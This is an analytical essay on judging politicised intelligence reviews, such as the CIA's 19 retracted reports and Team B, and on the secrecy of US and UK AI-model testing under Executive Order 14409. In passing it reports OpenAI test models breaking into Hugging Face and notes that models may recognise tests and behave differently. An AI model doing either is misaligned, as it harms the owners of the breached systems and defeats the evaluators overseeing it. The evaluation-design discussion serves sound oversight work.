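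Officials' statements about these reviews were often less careful than the reviews themselves. Ratcliffe announced that Obama's intelligence chiefs had "manipulated intelligence". Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, went further in ODNI's *New Evidence Uncovers Obama-Directed Creation of False Intelligence Report* (2025), alleging a "treasonous conspiracy" to manufacture the assessment. Herb and Lillis found that neither the CIA review nor the House report supported the claim that the assessment was manufactured.

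Democrats also overstated what the CIA review had found. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Response to DNI Gabbard’s Claims on Russian Election Interference in 2016* (2025) cited it as confirmation that the dossier had played no role in the assessment's conclusions. In the quoted passage, the CIA's analysts praised the assessment's rigour and did not mention the dossier. Elsewhere in the review, they wrote that referring to the dossier had damaged the integrity of the "aspired" judgement.

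New evidence can also emerge after a review ends. All the Senate's witnesses said they had seen no attempt to politicise the findings. In July 2025, ODNI (2025) released a statement by an intelligence officer who alleged pressure to misrepresent analytic judgements. One allegation does not outweigh the testimony of more than 40 witnesses, but an evaluator should ask whether the committee interviewed this officer and, if not, who drew up the witness list.

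### The nineteen withdrawn reports

On 20 February 2026 Ratcliffe ordered the CIA to retract or substantially revise 19 reports from the previous decade. According to the CIA (2026), the reports fell short of tradecraft standards and were not independent of political considerations. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outsiders the president appoints, had identified the 19 after reviewing hundreds. An internal review under the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, reached the same conclusion.

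The agency released redacted versions of three of the reports. One, from January 2015, covered pressure on LGBT activists in the Middle East and North Africa. Another, from July 2020, warned that shortages of contraceptives during the pandemic threatened economic development. The third, from October 2021, described women's role in recruiting for violent white extremist groups. Each was written under a different administration, including Trump's first. The announcement did not specify which standard any of them had broken.

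Stabile (2026) defends the report on extremism in *Pulling Reports, Playing Politics*. He points out that it dealt with supporters of two groups named in Trump's own 2018 counterterrorism strategy. He also argues that the report held up well, because an American woman, Dallas Humber, went on to produce propaganda and recruit for a white supremacist network, and was sentenced to 30 years in prison in 2025. Humber is a striking example, but Stabile chose her with hindsight, and an accurate report can still be slanted. His point about the strategy is stronger because it shows that the subject was a government priority before the administration changed.

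He also objects to the board's members, who include Katie Miller, a former Trump administration official, and Devin Nunes, who ordered the House report on the 2016 assessment when he was a Republican committee chairman. Nunes had already spent years disputing the agencies' work, so a critic would expect him to find fault, but his membership does not show that the board was wrong about any particular report.

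Brian O'Neill, a retired senior CIA officer who used to review the president's daily intelligence briefing, read the three reports for The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem*. He found that they made clear judgements, cited evidence and did not recommend policy. Other former officials have told reporters much the same. O'Neill argues that a politically sensitive subject is not itself evidence of bias, since analysts write about the subjects officials ask about.

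The Federalist's *CIA Yanks 19 Docs Compromised by Leftist Activism* (2026) describes the 2015 report differently, as advocating LGBT academic programmes in the region's universities. Advocacy would be a serious fault, because ICD 203 forbids analysis that promotes a policy, but only describing what might help activists would not. Readers can check the wording of this report, but not of the 16 that the CIA did not release.

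Senator Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate committee, supported the retractions for another reason. According to Lyngaas (2026), in *CIA retracts intel reports that agency says failed to meet standards*, he had been returning such reports to the CIA for years because they "contain no intelligence". This complaint about usefulness might be a sensible reason for an agency to stop writing reports that its customers do not want, but it would not show that the old ones were biased.

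The Federalist, which favoured the retractions, said the review covered 300 reports and that it was unclear how the board had selected them. If the board drew them at random, 19 failures would suggest that about 6 per cent of the CIA's reports had similar faults. If it searched for words such as "LGBT" or "gender", the 19 would show only that its members disliked some reports on those subjects. An unnamed official told The New York Times that most of the unreleased reports concerned diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Fox News. That fits either a targeted search or a random sample in which the faults were concentrated in reports on those subjects.

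### Team B and the Soviet threat

An earlier version of the same White House board had also brought in outsiders to correct the CIA. In the mid-1970s its members believed that the agency was underestimating the Soviet Union. They had some grounds, because American estimates in the 1960s had understated how many long-range missiles the Soviets would build. In 1976 the CIA's director, George H. W. Bush, agreed to let outside panels examine the secret evidence and write rival estimates. The best-known panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet strategic aims and came to be called Team B.

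The organisers deliberately chose people who took a gloomier view of Soviet intentions than the agencies did. The panel concluded that CIA analysts had counted weapons carefully but wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. It believed the Soviets were seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war.

Team B's criticism of the analysts' assumptions was reasonable, and historians still argue about Soviet doctrine. But its predictions about weapons were poor. It suggested that the Soviets might have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had fewer than half that many. It also found no evidence of a new Soviet system for detecting submarines by means other than sound, yet suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Under that reasoning, failing to find evidence of a threat could never count against its existence.

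An internal review in 1989 found that the CIA, too, had overestimated the pace of Soviet weapons modernisation from 1974 to 1986. Team B had therefore pushed analysts further in the wrong direction. The Senate Intelligence Committee examined the exercise in 1978 and criticised the panel for representing only one part of the range of opinion.

A panel of committed critics can still help find weak assumptions, but it should not also decide whether its own criticisms are right. Bush could have appointed a second panel that thought the CIA too gloomy, then asked people outside both panels to score both sets of forecasts as events unfolded.

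### Dismissals and the analytic ombuds

Analysts may change what they write if they think an unwelcome conclusion could get them fired. In May 2025 Gabbard dismissed the two most senior officials of the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments. As Stabile notes, the council had reportedly contradicted the administration's account of links between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua. The administration had used those alleged links to justify deporting people under a wartime law. The council judged that Venezuela's government was probably not directing the gang, though the FBI partly dissented.

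Gabbard's office accused the two officials of politicising intelligence. But while analysts were working on the assessment, her acting chief of staff, Joe Kent, had emailed to ask for a rewrite so that nobody could use it against her or the president. The email shows he was worried about the political effect as well as the evidence. If the assessment broke a tradecraft standard, ODNI could have published a review identifying the breach before dismissing anyone.

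Analysts who face such pressure can complain to ODNI's analytic ombuds, a role the director must fill under the 2004 intelligence reform law. The ombuds can advise analysts, mediate, recommend changes and open inquiries into bias or political pressure, but cannot order an agency to rewrite a report.

The most important public example is a January 2021 report to the Senate committee by the ombudsman, Barry Zulauf, about how the agencies had analyzed foreign interference in the 2020 election. He found that analysts working on Russia and China had defined interference differently, and that some China analysts had been reluctant to put their work forward because they disagreed with the administration's policies. He also found that senior officials had distorted or delayed work on Russia. Ratcliffe, then Director of National Intelligence, cited the findings about China to support his view that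 analysts had played down Chinese interference.

Zulauf's findings are credible partly because they embarrassed both the analysts and their political bosses. But an ombuds depends on analysts coming forward, and works for the director they may be complaining about. Curlee argues in *What They Want to Hear* (2026) that firings and withdrawn security clearances are teaching intelligence staff to stay silent. *CIA Concerns* (Outside the Beltway, July 2026) discussed a survey in which CIA analysts expressed concern about political influence on their work. A drop in complaints could therefore mean that pressure has eased, or that analysts have become afraid to complain. Comparing the number of complaints with the results of a confidential survey would help show which explanation is right.

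### Safeguards for graders

After the February retractions, Sen. Mark Warner, the Senate committee's senior Democrat, insisted in *Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner Denounces Politicization of Intelligence Products* (2026) that such judgements "must be made by intelligence professionals". That would keep out political appointees, but professionals also have reputations and colleagues to protect. A mixed panel would be better, with some members chosen by each party and some career analysts who did not work on the reports. It would still need rules to limit how much its members' preferences could affect their judgements.

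An organization with a stake in the result should first publish its grading criteria and the number of reports it will read, then draw the reports at random from a complete list. To examine a particular subject, it can draw another sample and report those results separately. At least three graders should mark each report independently.

Where possible, graders should not know who wrote a report or which administration was in office. Suppose graders who have this information fail 12 of 30 reports from the previous administration and 3 of 30 from the current one. Another group grades the same 60 reports without names, dates or other clues, and fails 6 from the previous administration and 5 from the current one. That would suggest politics, rather than the quality of the reports, explained most of the gap in the first group's grades.

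Hiding the date does not always work, because anyone who reads about contraceptive shortages in a pandemic can guess the year. For such subjects, an evaluator could write a matching report with the same structure and quality of evidence but the opposite political slant. A grader who fails a report on women in white extremist groups should also fail an equally well-sourced one on women in violent left-wing groups.

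For each report that fails, the panel should publish the standard it broke and a sentence explaining how. For example, the panel could say that a report relied on a single advocacy group for its main claim, without naming the group or the country. The CIA could have done this for all 19 reports without releasing any more of them.

The analysts should see the criticism before the verdict is final and be able to publish a short reply, anonymously if necessary. They might show that the graders had overlooked an annex, or that a customer had asked for the analysis the graders were calling advocacy.

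The agency should also keep the original report, marked as withdrawn, with the grades and the reply attached. Nagaland Post's *CIA retracts 19 intel reports over bias concerns*, citing The Washington Post, said the CIA was going to delete the retracted reports from its databases. If the CIA keeps no other copies, a later panel won't be able to regrade them.

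## What government AI testing bodies now keep secret

Readers who doubt the CIA's reasons for withdrawing 19 reports can look up the standards the agency says the reports broke. Readers who doubt a US government test of a new AI model have less information to check, because the government publishes considerably less than Britain does. It has classified the threshold for giving a model special treatment, has not published its rules for developers, and has apparently released no test results since July 2026.

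### What CAISI does

CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), focuses its tests on abilities that matter for national security, such as breaking into computers. Its budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

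CAISI gets its models through voluntary agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test a model before and after its release. Developers often provide a version with its safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure abilities the safeguards might otherwise hide. Experts from other agencies may take part, and some of the work can be done in classified settings.

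By May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that developers had not released. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) gives the same figure for published evaluations, but NIST counted only completed ones. This difference affects how much the public lost from the later order to stop publishing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency. Much American testing was therefore hidden from the public before that order.

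CAISI also chose which results to release, so its public reports were not a fair sample of its work. Some of its best-known reports evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Someone who read only those reports would learn a lot about how far Chinese models trailed American ones, but much less about what an unreleased American model could do.

### A secret threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave several departments 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. A model whose abilities pass a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The order covers only cyber abilities, not others such as helping to make biological weapons.

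The order gives the NSA's director the final say, but its wording leaves unclear over what. It mentions the assessments, the threshold and the sharing of results, then states that the director shall make "such a determination". The most natural reading is that the director sets the threshold. Merve Hickok, who heads research at the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes it to mean that the director rules on each model. Senator Ted Budd takes it to mean that the director decides who sees the results. The director must consult several officials first, but not CAISI. The Commerce Department, through NIST's director, has only a consulting role in designing the process.

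Suppose two companies' models both score 60 on the benchmark, but the government treats only the first as a covered frontier model. It may have raised the threshold from 55 to 65 between the two tests for a sound technical reason, or someone may have wanted to help the second company. Outsiders who can't see the scores or the threshold can't tell which.

The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers would let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before they gave it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The order states that none of this authorises a compulsory licence for releasing a model.

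The government has other ways to apply pressure, however. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended public access worldwide within ninety minutes, according to *Complaint* (2026), which the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in a lawsuit over the framework. At first, only a limited group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, and the government did not disclose who they were or its criteria for choosing them. It lifted the controls on 30 June. Developers would presumably consider this episode when deciding whether to volunteer for a review.

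### The order to stop publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal, citing several people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop issuing public reports on leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The Standing adds that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials responsible for the halt, which was to last while the government put the executive order into effect.

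Despite the halt, CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it had finished on 8 July. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) called it probably the most capable open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) at its release. The full report runs to 21 pages, with charts, error bars and descriptions of the benchmarks. In it, NIST rated GLM-5.2's cyber abilities below those of named American models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

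Two weeks later CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly assessed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI had released on 16 July. They published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's planned open-weight release. One test measured whether a model could turn a given software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, against an average of 76.2 per cent for the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. This time the assessment did not name the American models, so readers could not tell which company's model was the most dangerous.

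Kimi K3 appears to be the last model on which CAISI has published results. In August, Representative Ro Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary why CAISI had also stopped publishing about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (Khanna, 2026). Judging by his letter, public reporting had narrowed even for the models the government was most willing to discuss.

The centre was still contributing to public work on testing methods in late 2026, although the Associated Press reported on 8 November that it had stopped publishing its research. On 28 October Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of AI models in chemistry, through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November the centre released draft guidance on measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using a model.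 NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments until 22 February. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's term for AI.) By early December 2026 outsiders could again comment on how the government should test models, but they could not see the test results for any recent American model.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the technology news site The Information, reported in October that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. That month Trump also put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. The centre has had no permanent head since its last one resigned, and his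 predecessor lasted only days.

Some people think the White House connection could bring the centre more influence and money. Critics told the Associated Press they worry that officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has produced an example of this, but outsiders would be unlikely to find one while the results stay unpublished.

### The framework and the lawsuit

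The administration finished its voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. According to Protect Democracy, an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold. In a joint filing two weeks later, it narrowed its request to the framework, the identities of the trusted partners, the legal basis for the scheme and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a related clearinghouse for software flaws.

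On 30 October the government refused to release any records on its AI testing framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* noted that the government had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The most detailed account of the refusal, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) from the small news site Bot Mutiny, summarises the government's index of the withheld records.

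| Records withheld | Pages | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cyber security information, privileged advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | Privileged advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cyber security law, confidential business information |

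The index shows that the framework is only seven pages long and that the government wrote to companies about trusted partners 28 times between 25 June and 17 September. The government cited the draft order as the scheme's legal basis, but also refused to release that order.

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but the White House official said in August that the framework was unclassified. The official may have been wrong, someone may have classified the document later, or part of it may describe the secret threshold. The last explanation would justify blacking out a few lines, but the government said it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the framework.

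### The case for secrecy and the case against

The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Hickok (2026) sharply criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but she accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the tasks would also let developers train their models on them, which would spoil the test. Developers that lend the government unreleased models with the safeguards removed need to know that competitors will not learn their trade secrets. The order requires protection for confidentiality and intellectual property, without which fewer companies would volunteer.

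The claim that test results help attackers is also reasonable, since criminals can use high scores to choose which model to steal or trick. But it fits poorly with what the government has published. Its July reports covered one open-weight model and another whose weights were about to be released. A developer cannot monitor or cut off people who run such a model on their own computers, so announcing that GLM-5.2 probably had the best cyber abilities of any open-weight model was arguably more useful to criminals than publishing a closed American model's score would have been. Officials may have decided that defenders needed the warning. The government may also care more about protecting American developers' secrets than about keeping scores from attackers, or it may like to publicise an American lead.

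In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Senator Budd (2026) supports a role for the NSA but asks them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argues that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports on DeepSeek helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. Budd is a Republican, like the president, and his argument does not depend on distrusting the administration.

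Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to the Trump administration in August after the restrictions on Anthropic's models. *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), published by Gillibrand's office, criticizes the standards for judging whether a model threatens national security as opaque. The senators wanted a single government-wide process and feared that unpredictable restrictions would drive customers to foreign models. The government technology publication MeriTalk reports that they asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary. Intelligence committees have long used that arrangement, and it would let the government explain its policy without disclosing the benchmark.

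Hickok mainly objects to the lack of oversight, since the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role. She contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where regulators publish their criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records. She may be overstating the auditors' exclusion, because an executive order cannot cancel their existing legal powers. But the CIA refused to cooperate with them in the 1990s, which shows how little those powers can achieve. She also predicted that freedom-of-information requests would fail, as they have so far.

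The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, accuses the administration of using its regulatory power to play companies off against one another. He works for Protect Democracy, which is suing, so this is one side's case. But publishing the criteria for choosing trusted partners would help answer the accusation and reveal far less than publishing the partners' names.

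Protect Democracy also argues that secrecy slows safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By the end of August, OpenAI had published a 37-page account, and outside evaluators had published their own, based on about 1,300 transcripts. Researchers who read both accounts still could not find out whether the government would look for the same behaviour in its review. Disclosure is easier after an attack, once the victim has had time to fix the weakness, but the government could still name the broad kinds of behaviour it tests for without revealing any of the test tasks.

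The Congressional Research Service warns that keeping sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

### What Britain publishes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose ministers answer to Parliament for its work. It publishes results for named American models. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes the institute's report on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks from start to finish. The institute also assessed the model's safeguards and compared the results with those from an earlier evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

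The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* combines results from many models. Its charts show how success rates have changed since 2023 on cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty, from those a non-expert could do to those that need an expert. Other charts cover simplified versions of tasks such as an AI system copying itself to other computers. Combined results reveal little about any one company's secrets, but readers may not be able to tell from them whether one model is much more dangerous than the rest.

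The institute also gives some of its advice in public. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the institute treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare, because attackers will soon have similar tools without the safeguards. Readers could compare the four-month estimate with CAISI's July report only because both bodies had published. The report fits the estimate, as it found that GLM-5.2, released in June, had cyber abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, released in February.

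The British institute decides what to release, so its public reports may not be typical of its tests. Outsiders also cannot learn from these reports everything the institute tells developers or ministers in private, or whether anyone followed its advice.

| What an outsider might want to know | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Partly public: a count, and the names of a few models | Partly public: the names of some models |
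| Method | Partly public: draft guidance and a chemistry benchmark, but not the cyber benchmark | Partly public: the kinds of task and simulation |
| Result | Partly public: two Chinese models in July 2026, and apparently none since | Partly public: some named models, and overall trends |
| Advice given | Secret | Partly public: general advice to defenders |
| Action taken | Partly public: the June restrictions on Anthropic, but not the list of trusted partners | Secret, unless a developer or minister announces it |

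## Which of these methods work for AI testing bodies

AI testing bodies are easier to evaluate than intelligence agencies in one important respect, even when their findings are secret, because their tests can be repeated. If a tester reports that an AI model cannot break into a power company's network, the tester or anyone else with the same model and tasks can repeat the test the next morning. An intelligence agency cannot rerun events to check an analyst's judgment that a coup was unlikely.

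### How testing a model differs from assessing a country

Developers often release a model within weeks of a government test. Thousands of outsiders then use it, and some try what the testers tried. For instance, anyone who doubted the joint assessment of Kimi K3 could check it with similar tasks as soon as the weights came out. Outsiders can rarely check an intelligence agency's assessment of a foreign leader's intentions.

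One recorded demonstration is enough to prove that a model can do something dangerous. Repeating a test is less useful for confirming that a model cannot, because it shows only that this test does not bring out the ability. A better prompt or more computing time might. Evaluators should therefore give the most scrutiny to reports that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

Other differences make AI testing bodies harder to evaluate. CAISI has completed dozens of evaluations in total, while an intelligence division may write hundreds of judgements in a year. Developers also retrain models or add safeguards after testing, so an outsider who gets a different result may have tested a different model. Finally, developers use the results and also grant access to the models. An intelligence agency doesn't need its target's permission, but a testing body that embarrasses a developer may not get access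 to that developer's next model.

Nobody appears to have tried the full set of methods on an AI testing body, so the verdicts below are inferences from how the methods performed in intelligence work. The last column lists any published proposal that would help.

| Method | Verdict | Main reason | Published proposal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading against written standards | Works with changes | Intelligence standards do not cover how hard testers tried | Yes, several reporting standards |
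| Scoring forecasts | Works as it stands, once assessments contain forecasts | Answers arrive within months, and a second test can supply some of them | In part |
| Judging warnings | Works with changes | Evaluators can retest the old version after a fix | No |
| Surveying customers | Fails as a single figure, but helps if split | Developers are few and have a stake in the result | No |
| Sending in inspectors | Works with changes | No inspector general covers everyone involved | Yes, for outside assessors |

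### Written standards need new criteria

Much of ICD 203 applies to AI testing, including its requirement to consider other explanations. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, but it may also have refused to help, misread the instructions or run into a bug in the test.

ICD 203 has no standard for elicitation, which means drawing out abilities a model may not show by default. The amount of elicitation can change whether testers judge a model dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which a model averages 47.3 per cent on a test under standard conditions, but 63.7 per cent with extra supporting software, more computing resources and the best of five attempts. If the threshold for danger were 60 per cent, a team that tested only under standard conditions would clear the model, while a team that used the extra elicitation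 would not.

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, and McCaslin and colleagues think it would extend easily to cyber security. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The standard has 28 criteria, and a grader gives a report a full point, half a point or nothing for each. For example, a report earns half a point for listing the elicitation methods, and a full point for describing them in detail, including how the testers designed their prompts and how much computing time they allowed.

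Several of the criteria would improve intelligence reports too. Testers should state which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. They should say what evidence would prove their conclusions wrong, make near-term predictions, disclose notable disagreements, and state how long they had to interpret the results before release.

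McCaslin and colleagues suggest that when details are too sensitive to publish, a developer show them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the public report. This arrangement would suit classified work. But a government institute that writes the report itself can't also be the independent party, so a cleared reviewer or an allied country's institute could take that role.

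Government testers have also written joint guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Britain and the European Union. It recommends dividing the test questions into three separate sets. Testers explore with a handful, adjust their methods on another 70 to 80 per cent, and use the remaining 20 to 30 per cent only for the final score. If they adjust and score on the same questions, their prompts may suit those particular questions and overstate what the model can do.

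The network also wants testers to keep full logs and report any sign that a model recognised the test, because the model might then behave differently. However, a model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it.

This guidance doesn't cover interpreting results, testing safeguards, or most of the special problems of testing AI agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools. A serious cyber assessment involves all of these. CAISI's own draft guidance, introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, does cover analysing and reporting results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy. Reliability matters differently for misuse, because an attacker who can try a thousand times may be content with a model that succeeds once in ten attempts.

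NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may misstate their uncertainty. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, acknowledges that the lack of technical standards makes outside assessments hard to compare.

A grading sheet for a classified assessment could combine these proposals with two further criteria.

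| Criterion | What the grader looks for | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model tested, and which safeguards were on | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Effort | Prompts, tools, staff time and computing budget | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Threshold | The score that would change the verdict, fixed in advance | McCaslin and colleagues |
| Limits | What the test could not show about real attacks | McCaslin and colleagues |
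| Separate questions | Final questions that played no part in the tuning | International Network |
| Awareness | Signs that the model recognised the test | International Network |
| Repeatability | Whether a second team could rerun the test from the logs | Inference |
| Advice | Whether the advice to officials follows from the results | Inference |

The graders need the logs as well as the report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that STREAM covers only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it honestly. They also had five people try a near-final version on two model reports, and clarified the wording afterwards. That trial did not show how closely graders would agree on classified assessments. Until somebody measures this, at least three graders should mark each assessment independently, as with intelligence reports.

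### Forecasts are easier to score

A typical test report describes what a model can do today, so it contains no forecast to score. McCaslin and colleagues already ask for near-term predictions, and adding a probability and a date to each would be a small step.

A testing body could, for example, forecast a 70 per cent chance that by 31 March somebody outside government will publicly show the model completing a named type of attack without human help. It would know the answer within months. But criminals don't publish their results, so the model could complete such an attack without the scorer learning of it.

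Testing bodies can avoid this problem by having a second team repeat the test. Suppose a model fails ten hacking tasks. The testers could state a 15 per cent chance that another cleared team, given twice the time, will get it to complete at least one of them. The second team can then find out whether it does without publishing anything, whereas there is no comparable way to check a forecast about a coup.

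These forecasts also encourage testers to be honest about how thorough they were. If a rushed team forecasts only a 2 per cent chance that the second team will succeed, and it does succeed, the forecast gets a Brier score of 0.96, close to the worst possible score of 1. But each second test costs at least as much as the first, so a testing body could afford to run one in only a sample of cases.

Some forecasts will lapse, for example because the developer cancels the release. The testing body should publish how many lapsed and why. Otherwise, it could quietly drop the ones that were going badly.

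### Warnings can survive a fix

Suppose testers warn a developer that its new model will help strangers write working attack code, the developer fixes the flaw before release, and no attack follows. An evaluator can still check the warning by running the test on the old and new versions. If the warning had been about an invasion that never happened, the evaluator might never learn whether it was a false alarm.

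If the old version still writes the attack code and the new one does not, the warning was right and the fix worked, at least for those prompts. If both versions write it, the warning was right but the fix failed. If neither does, the original finding may have been a fluke. A model's answers to the same prompt can vary, so the evaluator should run the test many times on each version. The evaluator should also try new prompts in case the developer blocked only the old ones.

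This solves only part of the prevention problem, because it cannot show whether anybody would have used the flaw to cause harm. It also depends on the developer keeping the old version and letting testers back in. Because CAISI's access is voluntary, it would be wise to settle both points in the agreement, before testing produces a finding the developer would rather not revisit.

An AI testing body's misses are easier to count than an intelligence agency's, because outsiders keep probing a model after its release. An evaluator can list the dangerous abilities that outsiders discover and check whether the testers had looked for each one. If the testers looked for an ability and found nothing, their elicitation was probably too weak, and if they never looked, their planning was at fault. The list will omit abilities that only criminals know about.

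### Surveys have to separate developers from officials

Developers are effectively CAISI's customers. ExecutiveGov, a news site about government business, describes the centre as industry's primary liaison within the US government for testing commercial AI. The government departments that decide what to do about a dangerous model are also customers. A developer may want a quick test that doesn't delay its launch, while an official may want to learn about problems early.

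When CAISI signed agreements with three more developers in May 2026, a senior vice president of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised its expertise and voluntary approach, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The praise may be deserved, but it came on the day of the announcement, before the new agreements could have produced any results, and software companies have obvious reasons to prefer voluntary testing. A survey that combined such views with those of security officials would produce a number with no clear meaning.

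Developers and officials should get different questions. A developer can say whether the government's testers found anything its own staff had missed, and an evaluator can check the answer against the company's earlier test records. An official can say which decision the assessment affected and whether it arrived in time. Companies that receive early access as trusted partners would be a third group.

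Only five developers had signed up by May, so one changed answer would move their satisfaction score by 20 percentage points, and an unhappy developer would be easy to identify. An evaluator would learn more from confidential interviews by someone outside the centre than from a rating form.

### Who could inspect CAISI and the NSA

No single inspector general covers the whole American system.

| Body | Inspectors general | Main committees of Congress |
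|---|---|---|
| CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department's | House Science, Senate Commerce |
| NSA, in the Defense Department | The NSA's own and the Pentagon's | Intelligence and armed services committees of both houses |
| White House officials who coordinate AI policy | None | Whichever committee can persuade or compel them to testify |

The Commerce Department's inspector general already reviews technical work at NIST. According to a headline in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the office called for changes to how NIST manages its software vulnerability database. The House Science Committee (2026) prepared a January hearing on the administration's AI Action Plan. Neither is a review of CAISI's assessments, but either body could conduct one.

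A review by one inspector general could still miss the most important step of an assessment. An assessment might begin with testing by CAISI, go to the NSA for a decision on whether the model is a covered frontier model, and end with advice from the White House. The Commerce inspector general would see the first step and the NSA's inspector general would see the second. A joint review, which members of Congress could request, would cover both.

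Inspectors would have many claims to test. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report published by KIRO 7, cites an unnamed official who said the model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computers during a test that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies. Intelligence agencies have long had secret successes of this kind, and a cleared reviewer could ask which weaknesses the agencies already knew about and whether their usual tools would have found the rest.

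### Liu's proposal for outside assessors

In October 2026, Mingyan Liu proposed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* that the testing of models under Executive Order 14409 be moved out of the NSA. Liu objects that the NSA's director would both help write the classified tests and decide which models pass the threshold, with no outsider to catch mistakes.

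Liu would give the testing to federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit or university-run institutes that work mainly for the government, and many already have secure laboratories and staff with security clearances. The candidates include centres run by MITRE, the Institute for Defense Analyses, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Carnegie Mellon University.

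1. The agencies named in the order write the classified tests.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre.
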